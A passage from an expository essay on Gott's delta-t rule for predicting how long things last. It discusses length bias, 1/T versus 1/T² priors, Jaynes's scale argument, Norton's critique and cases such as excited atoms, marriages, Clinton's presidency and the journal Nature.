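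The reply is more persuasive when nobody can tell which ages are unusual. A visitor who has never heard of geysers doesn't know whether five years is early or late, so they can't tell whether the rule's forecast is too high or too low. An interval that is right half the time for people who arrive at random may then be better than nothing. But a visitor who then states a probability for this particular geyser is choosing a survival function, knowingly or not.

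### Which processes the prior describes

Monton and Kierland answer Caves and Olum together, first by questioning what the prior describes. Caves and Olum take it to describe all processes of a kind, past, present or future. Monton and Kierland see nothing in Gott's presentation that requires this. The prior could equally describe the processes that exist now, in which case it already includes length bias, and multiplying it by T would count that bias twice.

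Suppose the visitor's probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 describe the geysers spouting in the park today. A sign that reads five years then does make the short kind ten times as likely as the long kind, and the chance of another 95 years is 1/11. Caves would get the same answer. For the two kinds to be equally common among spouting geysers, ten short ones must start for every long one. Putting those starting proportions into the ratio of survival probabilities also gives 1/11.

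The two sides do the same arithmetic with different inputs. Caves says in his later paper that Gott's rule follows if Gott's prior describes processes already known to be in progress. The reply therefore answers the charge that the derivation contains bad algebra, but it doesn't show that the prior describes walls, journals or species well.

Whether to divide by T depends on where the figures come from. A theatre archive with the opening and closing nights of every play describes all plays, so dividing its figures by T is wrong. Dividing is right for a traveller's impression of how long monuments last, because that impression comes mostly from monuments that are still standing and exaggerates how long they usually last.

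Monton and Kierland concede that rationality does not dictate which description to start from. They prefer the one that covers existing processes because their visitor, who knows nothing about geysers, would make the same numerical forecast for a geyser that is a given number of minutes old as for one that is the same number of years old, and both geysers exist now. But the choice matters because the same general-purpose prior leads to Gott's rule under one description and not under the other, and a visitor who knows nothing about geysers will struggle to find a reason for choosing either.

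### When the factor T applies

Monton and Kierland's other two replies concern how the observer comes across the process. The factor T rests on the assumption that processes start at random times. They point out that critics fault Gott for assuming a prior without evidence, yet make this assumption without evidence themselves. They also argue that if every process of a kind existed now, a random look would not favour the long ones, and no correction would be needed.

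Whether this restores Gott's reasoning depends on why the geysers all exist now. Suppose the park has ten geysers of each kind, all spouting, each at a random point in its life. The chance of being in its sixth year is 1/10 for a short geyser and 1/100 for a long one. Since there are equal numbers of each, a geyser in its sixth year is ten times as likely to be a short one as a long one, so Buch's calculation is correct in this case.

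Now suppose that the park opened only ten years ago and that one geyser of each kind has started every year since. Again there are ten of each, so a geyser picked at random is no more likely to be long than short. But no geyser is more than ten years old, so a long geyser is just as likely as a short one to be in its sixth year. The factors T and 1/T have both disappeared. A geyser aged 5 has a 50% chance of lasting another 95 years, just as it did in the older park.

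The ratio of survival probabilities therefore does not depend on a steady rate of starts. It is valid only if the processes that began at the relevant date have durations that follow w(T), and if the observer is no more likely to encounter those with a short future than those with a long one. Durations sometimes depend on the starting date. For example, Caves notes that life expectancy in Britain differs between people born at the start of the 19th century and people born in the second half of the 20th. A forecaster can account for this by using figures for people born at about the same time as the person in question.

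The third reply concerns observers who tend to arrive at a particular stage, which is harder to correct for. Suppose geysers are noisiest in their final year and attract most of their visitors then. A geyser that someone visits in its tenth year is probably short-lived, even though the park has one short-lived and one long-lived geyser at that age. Caves's formula would give even odds, which would be wrong because the noise that drew the visitor is also evidence about the geyser's future.

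Length bias disappears if observers come to see an event that happens once in the life of every process. The geysers described earlier, for example, each turn purple exactly once, so a ranger who takes visitors to the next purple phase will show them short and long geysers equally often, even though ten times as many long ones are spouting. If the phase comes at a random point in each geyser's life, there is no length bias to cancel the factor 1/T, and a purple geyser aged 5 is ten times as likely to be short as long.

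Monton and Kierland conclude from cases like these that present age can be a guide to the future even where Gott's own argument fails. They are right, but Caves's formula allows for this too, since whether a longer past makes a longer future more likely depends on w(T). Olum says that we learn from the age only that the total duration must be at least that long, but this can matter a great deal. A geyser aged 9 has an even chance of lasting another 50 years. A geyser aged 11 is certain to, because it has outlived every geyser of the short-lived kind.

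### Observers who could not have looked at another time

Bostrom, whom Monton and Kierland quote, says that to use Gott's method without the factor T, one must be convinced that one could have looked only while the process was going on. The Berlin Wall does not meet this condition, since tourists could visit Berlin in 1955 or 1995 and find no Wall. The length bias remains even though a tourist who found no Wall might have wondered about some other monument instead, because anyone who wonders about whatever happens to be standing will mostly pick things that last.

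Doubt about a whole class of processes needs different treatment. In the story of the passing bus, either all geysers last one hour or all last 100 years. If the park is so large that some geyser is always spouting, and the driver always goes to one, the visitor would see a spouting geyser in either case, so seeing one is not evidence for 100 years. Without another clue, such as the number of geysers spouting, the sign that reads nine minutes still favours one hour by almost 900,000 to 1. But if the bus passes one particular geyser that spouts only once, at a random date in a very long period, it is almost 900,000 times as likely to find the geyser spouting if geysers last 100 years, which brings the odds back to even.

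Olum draws a similar distinction with an experiment on people. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and fills ten numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If the experimenter picked all the subjects at random from a very large pool, you were a hundred times as likely to take part after tails. This offsets the lower chance of getting such a low number, so the probability of heads is 1/2. If the experimenter had decided to include you however the coin landed, your taking part is not evidence about the coin, and the low number raises the probability of heads to about 99%.

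Both calculations are correct, but people disagree about which one resembles the situation of a person asking how long humanity will last. Humans can observe their species only while it exists. Olum favours the random version because everyone in it can reason in the same way. The guaranteed version works only for a few subjects who were certain to be included, and he sees no reason to think that any of us had to exist.

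This position relies on the self-indication assumption, which says that your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. The assumption weights hypotheses by their number of observers, as the factor T weights them by duration. If a longer-lived humanity contains more people, it gives you more chances to exist, which cancels the doomsday argument's shift towards early extinction. Kopf, Krtouš and Page had already worked out this cancellation in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994).

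Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reject the self-indication assumption because of what it implies in another case. Physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother with the experiment that would decide between the theories, since the one with more observers is already about a trillion times as likely to be true. Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally likely, but suggests that theories proposing larger universes may deserve less initial credence.

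Bostrom and Ćirković answer with a case in which two theories agree on the size of the universe but not on how densely observers populate it. Nobody can observe the density directly, but the theories also differ on a subtler prediction that is easy to test by experiment. This time the physicists run the experiment, which has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the wrong result, and it favours the theory with fewer observers. The philosopher still gives that theory only one chance in a million. Bostrom and Ćirković's objection does not commit them to the doomsday argument, which they consider inconclusive on other grounds.

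The factor T is not in dispute for ordinary processes, such as the lifetimes of walls and the runs of plays. Olum notes that it needs no elaborate defence there, because the short-lived processes that an observer missed really did exist. For the human species, whether to include the factor depends on whether our own existence counts as evidence that humanity will last a long time. Someone who decides that it does not can leave out the factor, but Gott's forecast still requires a prior for how long intelligent species last.

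## The prior behind the rule

Gott's 1993 article does not mention a prior. As Caves reports the exchange, Buch objected in a 1994 letter that the delta-t argument leaves out the prior that Bayes's theorem requires. Buch worked out that this prior must be proportional to 1/T to produce Gott's rule. That prior has infinite total weight, and Buch concluded that the rule was unreasonable.

Gott accepted the calculation but not the conclusion. In his reply, he called 1/T the appropriate vague prior for someone who knows nothing about the size of the duration, and he did not consider its infinite total a problem. Buch had also noted that the rule contradicts exponential decay, which excited atoms follow, since an atom's age does not affect how much longer it will stay excited. Gott conceded that his method does not apply to an atom if the observer knows its decay rate, but he kept the method for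 atoms whose rate the observer does not know.

### Two routes to the same forecast

A prior of 1/T gives the same weight to every tenfold range of durations, so 1 to 10 years counts as much as 10 to 100 years or 100 to 1,000. Buch and Gott multiply this prior by 1/T, the chance of finding a process of duration T at its observed age, and drop every duration shorter than that age:

1/T × 1/T = 1/T², for T ≥ t_p

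The weights from t_p upwards add up to 1/t_p, so multiplying by t_p makes them sum to one. The posterior is therefore:

p(T, given t_p) = t_p/T²

The probability that the process lasts beyond some duration D is then t_p/D. Setting D to (1 + Y) × t_p gives 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's rule.

Caves reaches the same posterior from a prior of 1/T². Since length bias cancels the factor 1/T in his analysis, learning the age only rules out durations shorter than t_p. Rescaling what remains of 1/T² gives t_p/T² again. Caves presents this prior as what a person must believe to make Gott's forecasts, but doesn't recommend it for general use. He notes that it appears in none of Gott's publications.

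| | Buch and Gott | Caves |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/T | 1/T² |
| Effect of learning the age | Removes durations below t_p and multiplies the rest by 1/T | Removes durations below t_p |
| Posterior | t_p/T² | t_p/T² |

The two priors are compatible if they describe different collections. Among things that last at least a year, 1/T² implies that 90% end within ten years, 9% end between 10 and 100, and 0.9% end between 100 and 1,000, while 1/T gives those three ranges equal weight. Suppose that 1/T² describes all monuments ever built and that builders work at a steady rate. Length bias then multiplies the prior by T, which gives 1/T for the monuments standing today. A traveller who thinks a standing monument is as likely to last 10 to 100 years in total as 100 to 1,000 must therefore think that builders put up ten times as many of the shorter-lived kind.

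If 1/T instead describes all monuments ever built, Caves's method removes the durations below t_p and leaves 1/T for the rest. The total weight is still infinite, and almost all of it lies beyond any date the traveller could name, so the method gives no usable forecast.

### Jaynes's argument from units

The prior 1/T is named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who recommended it for positive quantities with no known upper limit. Monton and Kierland note that his reasons for it have convinced few people, because they seem to rely on a discredited form of the principle of indifference. They think the physicist E. T. Jaynes gave the strongest argument for it, in 1968.

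Suppose two visitors to the geyser park know nothing about how long geysers last. One thinks in minutes and the other in hours. Since neither has any information that would single out a particular length of time, Jaynes argues that both should use the same formula, each in their own unit. The weight that one visitor gives to a duration of between one and two minutes must then equal the weight that the other gives to between one and two hours. If this is to hold for any change of unit, multiplying T by a number α must divide the density by the same number:

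w(αT) = w(T)/α

Setting T to 1 shows that w(α) is proportional to 1/α, so 1/T is the only prior that qualifies. Monton and Kierland say that under this prior, a visitor who misread "ten years" on a sign as "ten minutes" should keep all the numbers in their forecast and change "minutes" to "years". The visitor should also make the same forecast whether they arrive on a Monday or a Tuesday.

Caves applies the same idea to the past and the future together. Changing the unit from hours to minutes multiplies both t_p and t_f by the same factor α, so a density over both has to fall by a factor of α². In his version of the Copernican principle, that density depends only on the total duration T, and 1/T² is the only prior that meets both conditions. This agrees with Jaynes's result for processes in progress. If their total durations follow 1/T, and the present is equally likely to fall anywhere within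 each duration, which contributes another factor of 1/T, the joint density is 1/T².

Jaynes's prior also answers part of Goodman's objection about cubed years. A 1/T prior for a duration implies a prior of the same form for its cube, because cubing turns equally weighted tenfold ranges into equally weighted thousandfold ranges. The forecast still changes, but only because the assumption about when visits fall changes. Someone with a good reason to spread visits evenly over years can therefore use Jaynes's prior without worrying about cubed years.

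The argument depends on the premise that the visitor has no idea of the time scale. Monton and Kierland call the argument "a beautiful result" but say that it seldom applies in practice, because people nearly always have some idea of how long the thing they are asking about will last.

### Gott's own defence

Monton and Kierland looked for Gott's reasons for choosing the 1/T prior and found only one argument, that any intelligent observer could adopt it. If all of them did, a poll of observers would have to bear out the Copernican principle, and the forecasts from this prior do agree with that principle. Gott also says that other people use and endorse the prior, and that speculation alone is unlikely to produce a smarter one, but neither remark is a reason to think the prior is correct.

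This would convince someone who already accepts that the Copernican principle leads to Gott's forecasts. But Monton and Kierland point out that it is circular for anyone who wants an independent reason to believe the delta-t argument, since the prior is supposed to provide that reason.

The poll is also too easy to pass. In the park with 10-year and 100-year geysers, visitors who know the true proportions pass it without using the 1/T prior, because the probabilities they give for each geyser lasting as long again average exactly 1/2 over all the geysers. Their individual forecasts are much better than Gott's.

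### What is wrong with an infinite total

Buch objected that Gott's rule needs an improper prior, meaning one whose total weight is infinite. With such a prior, the visitor cannot answer ordinary questions before seeing a sign. Under 1/T, for example, durations below one hour and durations above one hour both have infinite weight, so the visitor cannot say how likely a geyser is to stop within an hour of starting. Under 1/T², the weight is infinite only for very short durations.

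Monton and Kierland do not think this matters. They point to a system of axioms by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi in which every probability is conditional on something. A visitor who uses it needs opinions only about geysers of a given age, not about geysers in general. They acknowledge that others disagree, including the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach.

The prior 1/T does not integrate to one, but conditioning on the age t_p gives the posterior t_p/T², which does. Gott made this reply to Buch, and Caves thinks he was right. The philosopher Toby Ord agrees in *The Lindy Effect* (2023), a study of things whose expected future grows with their age. He treats 1/T as harmless because it becomes a valid distribution once it is conditioned on evidence.

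The rule also gives no usable average, because the mean of the posterior is infinite. To find the mean, we multiply each duration T by its probability density, t_p/T², which gives t_p/T, and integrate over all durations. Every tenfold range of durations adds the same amount, about 2.3 times the present age, and there are infinitely many such ranges. Ord does not think this makes the distribution physically impossible, since a mean is only a summary and nothing has to last forever. He is more worried that the mean depends entirely on durations far longer than any observed. If something nobody has thought of makes such durations impossible, the mean will be badly wrong.

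The prior 1/T² also conflicts with an assumption in Caves's analysis. To describe a collection of processes in progress, he divides by the mean duration of all processes, which he says must be finite. The mean is finite only if w(T) falls faster than 1/T² at long durations, so the only prior he says would justify Gott's forecasts is just outside the range his derivation covers. If geysers whose durations followed this prior had been starting at a steady rate forever, the number spouting today would be infinite.

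The conflict does not affect the forecast itself, because the mean duration does not appear in the ratio of survival probabilities that gives it. A limit on how long geysers can last would repair the derivation too, by making the mean finite at the long end. (A shortest possible duration would deal with the other end, and has no effect on a forecast for anything older than that.)

### Adding an upper limit

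Most people would accept some upper limit on how long something can last. Monton and Kierland suggest that the Sun's finite lifetime arguably sets one for every process on Earth, and they think such limits make most real priors proper. Gott's rule fails for something already close to the limit, because the rule would still give it an even chance of doubling in age. For something much younger, the limit's effect depends on which summary of the forecast we use.

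Take a monument that is 70 years old, keep the 1/T² shape, and suppose that no monument can last longer than M years. The median and mean of the total duration are then:

median = 2 × 70 × M / (70 + M)

mean = 70 × M / (M − 70) × ln(M/70)

| Longest possible duration | Median total duration | Mean total duration | Chance of at least 70 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 104 years | 113 years | 23% |
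| 1,000 years | 131 years | 200 years | 46% |
| 10,000 years | 139 years | 350 years | 50% |
| 1,000,000 years | 140 years | 670 years | 50% |
| No limit | 140 years | Infinite | 50% |

Raising the limit from 1,000 years to a million moves the median by nine years but more than triples the mean. Someone with only a vague idea of the limit can therefore still use the median, as long as the limit is far above the present age. Because the mean mostly reflects their guess about the limit, they can't use it. This is a problem for anyone estimating the expected cost of maintaining the monument, which depends on the mean.

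The median is much more sensitive to the shape of the prior. Sober reports that his colleague Martin Barrett noticed that Gott's calculation has no upper limit and asked what would happen if a system had at most another trillion years to go. One could give equal probabilities to equal stretches of time, but as Sober observes, this would put us at the very beginning of the system's life, the kind of special position Gott wants to avoid. For the monument, equal weight on every year up to a million gives a median total of about 500,000 years, compared with 140 under 1/T². Gott's forecast is therefore modest because 1/T² gives long durations so little weight, not because of the limit.

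### Using the rule more than once

Bayesians normally choose a prior once, and after each new piece of evidence the posterior becomes the next prior. Someone who applies Gott's rule twice to the same geyser seems to break this practice by going back to the 1/T prior each time. The forecasts for the Berlin Wall in 1969 and 1977 still agreed, and Monton and Kierland's geyser example shows why.

Their geyser is ten minutes old. If it is still spouting in ten minutes' time, a fresh use of the rule at the age of 20 minutes will give a 95% chance that it stops between the ages of about 20½ and 800 minutes. The alternative is to make a full forecast now and revise it on learning that the geyser has survived:

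| The geyser stops at an age of | Probability at 10 minutes | Probability after it survives to 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 minutes | 50% | 0% |
| 20 to about 20½ minutes | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| About 20½ to 800 minutes | 47.5% | 95% |
| More than 800 minutes | 1.25% | 2.5% |

Survival eliminates the top row, which held half the probability, and doubles the others. The result is the same 95%.

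The visitor should not multiply by 1/T again for the second observation, because someone who waits beside a geyser is in the same position as the tourist whom the bus brings to see one start. The second observation only rules out an end before 20 minutes. Multiplying by 1/T twice would give a posterior proportional to 1/T³ and lower the chance of lasting as long again from 1/2 to 1/4.

Although the forecasts agree, the median end date moves two years later for each year that a process survives, because the median total duration is twice the present age. A forecaster who kept announcing the new dates would look unwilling to admit a mistake. When Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, its median end date was 1977. A year later it would have been 1979, and by 1977 it would have been 1993.

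The later dates apply only if the Wall survives, so there is no mistake. In 1969 the rule gave it an 8/9 chance of lasting another year. If it did, the chance of its still standing after 1977 would rise from 1/2 to 9/16. If it did not, that chance would drop to zero. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives 8/9 × 9/16, which is 1/2, the same as the original forecast. Because the expected change is zero, nobody could make a sure profit by betting on how the forecast will change.

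Some postponement is normal in any forecast of this kind. The median end date for an excited atom moves back by one minute for each minute that it survives, because its chance of decaying in the next minute stays the same. Under Gott's rule the date moves back twice as fast, because survival also counts as evidence that the thing is durable. The rule's coherence does not show that survival is evidence of durability in walls, since someone who was certain that every wall lasts exactly 30 years would be coherent too.

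### Sober's demand for data

Sober objects to choosing any such prior without evidence. For some kinds of thing, older examples have more time left than younger ones, for others they have less, and for others age makes no difference. He thinks we can learn which pattern a given kind follows only by observation, and that Gott's assumption that we observe a thing at a random moment in its life is itself an empirical claim. Gott offers his rule for cases where there are no data. Sober expects most biologists would reply, "in the absence of data, you should go out and get some."

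Monton and Kierland answer that this advice is not much help when data are hard to get, and that even when they are easy to get, a person may want a forecast in the meantime. They then ask what Sober would say about two geysers in the park whose signs give their ages as ten minutes and ten years. A visitor would make the same forecast for both without the signs, but after reading them would not be surprised if the younger geyser stopped within five minutes and would be amazed if the older one did. Gott's rule gives these events probabilities of 1/3 and about one in a million. Someone who refuses to make any forecast without data about geysers has no reason to find one event more surprising than the other. Monton and Kierland find that hard to accept, especially if the older geyser has been spouting for millions of years.

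Monton and Kierland also imagine that Sober might reply that, for all the visitor knows, nearly all geysers last just over ten years, or most of those in the park started ten years ago and are now stopping one after another. It would then not be unusual for the older geyser to stop. They agree that this is possible, but they think it more likely that the visitor is in one of the many situations where it would be unusual. They admit that they are relying on intuition and that Sober's refusal to make a forecast is not irrational.

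The intuition is strong, but it supports less than Gott needs. Monton and Kierland concede that it may come partly from a guess about causes. Whatever has kept a geyser going for ten years is probably durable, such as a large reservoir, and will probably keep it going for longer. They find the same reasoning in Gott's remarks about the Seven Wonders of the World, of which only the pyramids, already the oldest by far when the list was made, still stand. The sturdy construction that has kept them standing also makes them likely to stand for a long time yet. This reasoning makes it plausible that the older geyser has longer to go, but it does not determine a specific probability. A prior under which two thirds of things last at least as long again as they already have would explain the visitor's amazement just as well as one under which half do.

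Sober mentions a rival default in a note. When scientists do not know how two quantities are related, they often start by assuming independence, and some statistical criteria favour that assumption when it fits the data about as well as the alternatives. Under that assumption, something's age would not help predict how much longer it will last. However, a forecaster who starts from independence still needs a hazard rate, and if they are unsure of the rate, long survival is evidence against the higher ones.

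### Whether ignorance can be a probability

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, argues more generally in *Cosmic Confusions* (2010) that no prior can represent a complete lack of evidence. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to one, so giving the claim a low probability means giving its denial a high one. Someone who spreads probability thinly over many possibilities is therefore committed to saying that the evidence counts against each of them, when there is no evidence either way.

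His example is the value of Planck's constant, a basic number in quantum physics, in other universes. If a known random process sets the value in each universe and spreads it widely, we have good reason to expect the value to fall outside any particular narrow range. If we know nothing about how the value arises, we have no reason to expect it inside or outside that range. A widely spread probability distribution represents both situations in the same way.

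Norton proposes giving the same neutral value to every claim that the evidence leaves open, including claims that cover many possibilities. Like Goodman, he argues that someone who knows nothing about a quantity is equally ignorant about it on any other scale. On this view, Gott is wrong to add up 38 of the 40 parts of a lifetime and get 95%, because evidence that is neutral about each part is also neutral about all 38 together.

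Norton traces the factor 1/T to the same source. The factor is meant to express that no moment in the process's life is preferred to any other. Giving every moment the same value, whatever the total duration, would express this. But probabilities must sum to one, so the value has to be smaller for longer durations, and this alone produces the shift towards an early end. Norton thinks learning the age should give us no reason to prefer any finite stretch of the future to any other.

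One step in his case against the Bayesian calculation is the mistaken claim that a forecast can be independent of the unit of time only if the posterior is proportional to 1/T, whose total is infinite. The posterior behind Gott's rule, t_p/T², sums to one and is also independent of the unit, because changing the unit changes the present age as well as the total duration. The chance that the 70-year-old monument reaches 140 is 70/140 in years and 25,550/51,100 in days, which is 1/2 either way.

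Norton's main objection does not depend on that step. In his example, a number could take any of infinitely many values, and someone arbitrarily assigns them prior probabilities, including 0.00095 for one value and 0.00005 for another. Evidence then rules out all the others, leaving the person 95% sure of the first value, although nothing they have learned favours it over the second. Gott's rule likewise makes the monument twice as likely to end between the ages of 70 and 140 as between 140 and 280. In Caves's version of the calculation, the monument's age only rules out an end before 70, so the two-to-one ratio was already in the prior.

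A drawback of Norton's alternative is that it gives the same support to the claim that the monument will fall during one particular hour next year as to the claim that it will fall during the century that starts with that hour. Anyone deciding whether to insure the monument needs to distinguish between the two. Norton can answer that he is describing what the evidence supports, and that people are free to hold opinions that go beyond it. Monton and Kierland could accept much of this, since they allow the prior to be a person's own opinion about existing processes. A forecast from 1/T would then be a reasonable opinion for someone who knows only the age, but that person could not claim that it follows from the evidence. Norton does not object to probabilities that rest on facts about the case, such as the physical chance that a radioactive atom will decay.

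## Cases where something is known about durations

Physicists can calculate how likely an excited atom is to decay in a given time, so they don't have to assume a prior. Caves imagines an atom whose excited state lasts 20 minutes on average. An observer learns that the atom has been in that state for 15 minutes. Another hour would be four times as long, so Gott's rule gives the state a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance of lasting that much longer. But an excited atom doesn't wear out, so its chance of lasting another hour is the same as it was at the start, e^(−60/20), or about 5%.

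Over a shorter period the rule looks much better. It gives the atom a 60% chance of another ten minutes, and the correct figure is 61%. This agreement is luck, because the atom's age happens to be close to its mean life. At other ages the rule can be far too low or far too high:

| Present age of the atom | Chance of another hour, Gott's rule | Chance of another hour, physics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2% | 5% |
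| 15 minutes | 20% | 5% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 5% |

Caves regards the wrong numbers as only a symptom. The underlying mistake is to use the atom's age at all.

### Too long and too short

Critics mostly choose cases where the rule overestimates the time left. In another of Caves's examples, someone knocks at the wrong house and finds a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. Under the rule, she has a 1/2 chance of living past 100 and a 1/3 chance of living past 150. The 95% range of 1.3 to 1,950 more years makes this error hard to see, because it is sure to include her actual remaining lifetime unless she dies within 1.3 years.

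For a child, by contrast, the rule underestimates how long they will live. It gives a ten-year-old only an even chance of reaching 20 and a 1/8 chance of reaching 80.

The same reversal happens with institutions. Caves suggests that one time scale affecting them is a generation, or 30 years, because loyalties and management change over that period. Suppose that institutions of some kind end at a constant rate and last 30 years on average. One that is eight years old, as the Berlin Wall was in 1969, has a 45% chance (e^(−24/30)) of lasting another 24 years, but the rule gives 25%. At age 20, the rule would be almost exactly right, and at 90 it would give 79%, although the chance would still be 45%.

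In 2007, Weatherson offered to bet that several things would outlast the rule's forecasts. The World Wide Web was then about 15 years old, so the rule gave it less than an even chance of surviving until 2025. It did survive. Weatherson had no record of how long such networks last, but one reader of his post pointed out that four million users are much less likely than four to all give up the Web within a short time. Knowing what keeps something going can therefore be enough to reject the rule's forecast, even without data on durations.

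### Known endings

The rule's errors are clearest when the total duration is known exactly. Caves imagines a prisoner whose captors will start a timer at some point in the next 24 hours and release poison gas when it has run for 30 minutes. They drug the prisoner, who wakes to find that the timer has been running for 20 minutes. Gott's rule gives a 2/3 chance that the timer will run for at least ten more minutes and a 1/2 chance that it will run for at least 20 more, but the gas will be released in exactly ten minutes, even if the prisoner woke at a random moment.

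Monton and Kierland use a more ordinary example, a colleague's class that is due to finish at a known time. If the class runs from ten to eleven and someone walks past at 10:40, the rule's 95% range for the time remaining is one minute to 26 hours, which includes the true answer of 20 minutes. But the rule also gives an even chance that the class will run for at least another 40 minutes, when the passer-by knows it will end in 20.

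In their marriage example, someone comes across a couple by chance one minute after the vows, unlike a wedding guest, who does not arrive at a random moment. The moment is random, but the rule still gives the couple only about one chance in 525,600 of reaching their first anniversary. Almost no marriage ends in its first minute, so learning that this one has survived a minute should hardly change anyone's forecast. The rule also fails for long marriages, giving a couple married for 40 years a 1/3 chance of staying married for another 80.

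### What Gott says about the limits

Gott would not defend all of these forecasts. He gave up the rule for atoms with a known decay rate, and in *New Scientist* he described it as most useful for things like the human race "for which there is no actuarial data available". He told readers that they could predict their own lifetimes better from statistics on people who have died. James Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, quotes him recommending the formula for cases "where your prior information is weak".

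But the same *New Scientist* article invites readers to forecast their current relationship, and there are plenty of statistics on marriages. In his 2007 paper, Gott applied the formula to the marriage of Prince Charles and Princess Diana, and to himself. He was 46.3 years old when *Nature* published his article, so the formula gave him a 95% chance of living for between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. He observed that he had already passed the lower limit, so the forecast would come true if he didn't pass the upper one. Caves notes that the formula also gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139.

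Caves accuses Gott of treating the rule as "applicable no matter what other information one has about the phenomenon in question". Caves knew of Gott's concession about atoms, but concluded from Gott's later conversations with the science writer Timothy Ferris that Gott accepted no restrictions. In 2008 Caves listed things Gott had applied the rule to, including Christianity, the Third Reich, General Motors and Microsoft, and remarked that Gott's "cautions don't cramp his style much". Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quotes Caves as saying he would be happy if Gott acknowledged that the rule was restricted to special circumstances.

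Monton and Kierland reply that Gott had made the restriction clear and that Caves's reading is uncharitable, because it turns the argument into an obviously bad one. Gott does state the restriction, but Caves's reading fits how he uses the rule. Even Monton and Kierland think that Gott sometimes ignores the restriction, and they give his remark about relationships as an example.

A deeper disagreement is over whether the rule still applies once data are available. Gott drops it for an atom with a known decay rate but keeps it for people and politicians, where he treats the statistics as a more precise way of making the same forecast. In his 2007 paper, he compares the rule to a telescope that places an X-ray source somewhere in a box one degree across. That result is still correct if a better telescope later places the source in a box half as wide.

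His example is Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the *Nature* article appeared. Gott made three forecasts for how much longer Clinton would stay in office, each with 95% confidence:

| Information used | Further days in office |
|---|---|
| The 127 days alone | 3 to 4,953 |
| The terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 |
| Constitutional rules and past rates of re-election, death and removal | 226 to 2,796 |

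Clinton left office 2,795 days later, so all three ranges were correct, the last by one day. Gott concludes that the extra information narrowed the forecast without contradicting the rule.

The comparison works for the ranges but not for the probabilities within them. When Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave him an even chance of leaving office within another 127 days and only a 9% chance of completing his first four-year term, although most of his predecessors had served at least that long. Anyone who accepted the historical record had to reject that 9%, just as anyone who knows an atom's decay rate has to reject the rule's 20%. Gott's reason for withdrawing the rule in the atom's case therefore applies to the president as well.

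### The dilemma

The rule gives false answers for atoms, birthdays and presidents if people may use it whatever else they know. Its defenders can avoid this by restricting it to cases where people know of no relevant time scale, but then people will rarely be able to use it.

Critics and defenders of the rule largely agree that people usually know more about a thing than its present age. Caves thinks that time scales are easy to identify for most things, including many of Gott's own examples. In his first paper he says that generations and human lifetimes affect governments and journals, and that walls and monuments also erode. Monton and Kierland concede that a person "often, perhaps always" knows more than the present age. Weatherson would restrict the rule further. He thinks the user needs both a lack of other information and a positive reason to think that the present moment is a random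 draw.

The mammal record, which Gott cites in support of his forecast for humanity, provides a time scale even for the human species, his best candidate for a process without data. From that record he calculates that a randomly chosen mammal species has a 95% chance of lasting between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. His rule gives a range of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years for humanity.

Gott's rule and the mammal record give similar upper limits for how long humanity will last, but different probabilities for shorter periods. Gott's rule gives humanity a 50% chance of lasting another 200,000 years. If species end at a constant rate and last two million years on average, as Gott assumes for mammals, the chance is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The risk of extinction over that period is then about 10%, a fifth of what the rule gives. Humans may be too unusual for the mammal record to be a good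 guide, but that claim would need support from facts about humans.

One reader of Weatherson's post said that in such cases people have plenty of information but don't know how to do the calculation. Biology, geology and the history of technology all provide facts relevant to how long humanity will last. The reader did not think the difficulty of combining these facts made the Copernican principle applicable. Caves makes a similar point about institutions. Statistical models of how long they last are poorly developed, and he thinks this is why Gott's predictions for them don't immediately look absurd, as they do for atoms and people.

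### When the time scale is uncertain

Gott has a reply that would let the rule apply to more cases. He says he uses the Jeffreys prior because he doesn't know the time scale, and he isn't claiming there is none. Suppose an atom has a decay rate that the observer does not know. If the observer gives equal weight to every tenfold range of mean lives for the atoms that are still excited, Gott's rule follows exactly. The atom's age would not help predict its remaining life if the rate were known, but here it is evidence about the rate, since an atom that has lasted a long time probably decays slowly.

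This works only if the observer allows for mean lives of any length. Suppose the observer knows that the mean life is between one minute and one day, and gives equal weight to each tenfold range within those limits. The chance that an atom will last at least as long again is then 48% at the age of one hour, very close to the rule's 50%, but 68% at one minute and 18% at one day. The rule is therefore a fair approximation for someone who knows the time scale only very roughly, as long as the present age is far from both ends of the possible range. It is less useful for institutions if Caves is right that their time scales are mostly between a few decades and a human lifetime, because few ages within that range are far from both ends.

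Monton and Kierland offer an alternative that keeps Gott's main idea but drops his numbers. They use the term "Gott-like shift" for any change in a forecast that gives older processes a longer expected future. Someone who meets two couples, one married for a few weeks and the other for many years, can reasonably expect the second marriage to last longer from then on. How much longer depends on what that person knows about marriages. In an "anti-Gott-like shift", greater age means a shorter expected future, as it does for people past infancy.

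Caves's treatment of *Nature* shows how such a shift can work alongside a known time scale. He first supposes that an established journal has a constant risk of closing and lasts 60 years on average. He then considers a compromise that keeps the 60 years but lets the risk fall as the journal gets older, on the principle that success breeds success. The table applies both assumptions, and Gott's rule, to a young journal and to *Nature* at its age in 1993:

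| Assumption | Chance of another 123 years at age 10 | Chance of another 123 years at age 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 13% | 13% |
| Risk that falls with age | 12% | 31% |
| Gott's rule | 8% | 50% |

In the middle row, as under Gott's rule, the older journal has better prospects, but the difference between the journals is much smaller. The predictions differ more over longer periods. The chance that *Nature* lasts another 492 years is 20% under the rule, 3% under the compromise and 0.03% under a constant risk.

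Monton and Kierland's approach avoids the dilemma because it uses whatever the forecaster knows. But the forecaster has to give up the formula 1/(1 + Y), which is attractive because it requires only an age. The 31% for *Nature* depends on the 60 years and on how quickly the risk falls, and Caves makes no special claim for either. The forecaster also needs some knowledge to tell whether the shift goes in Gott's direction, since it goes the other way for people.

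### A procedure for known time scales

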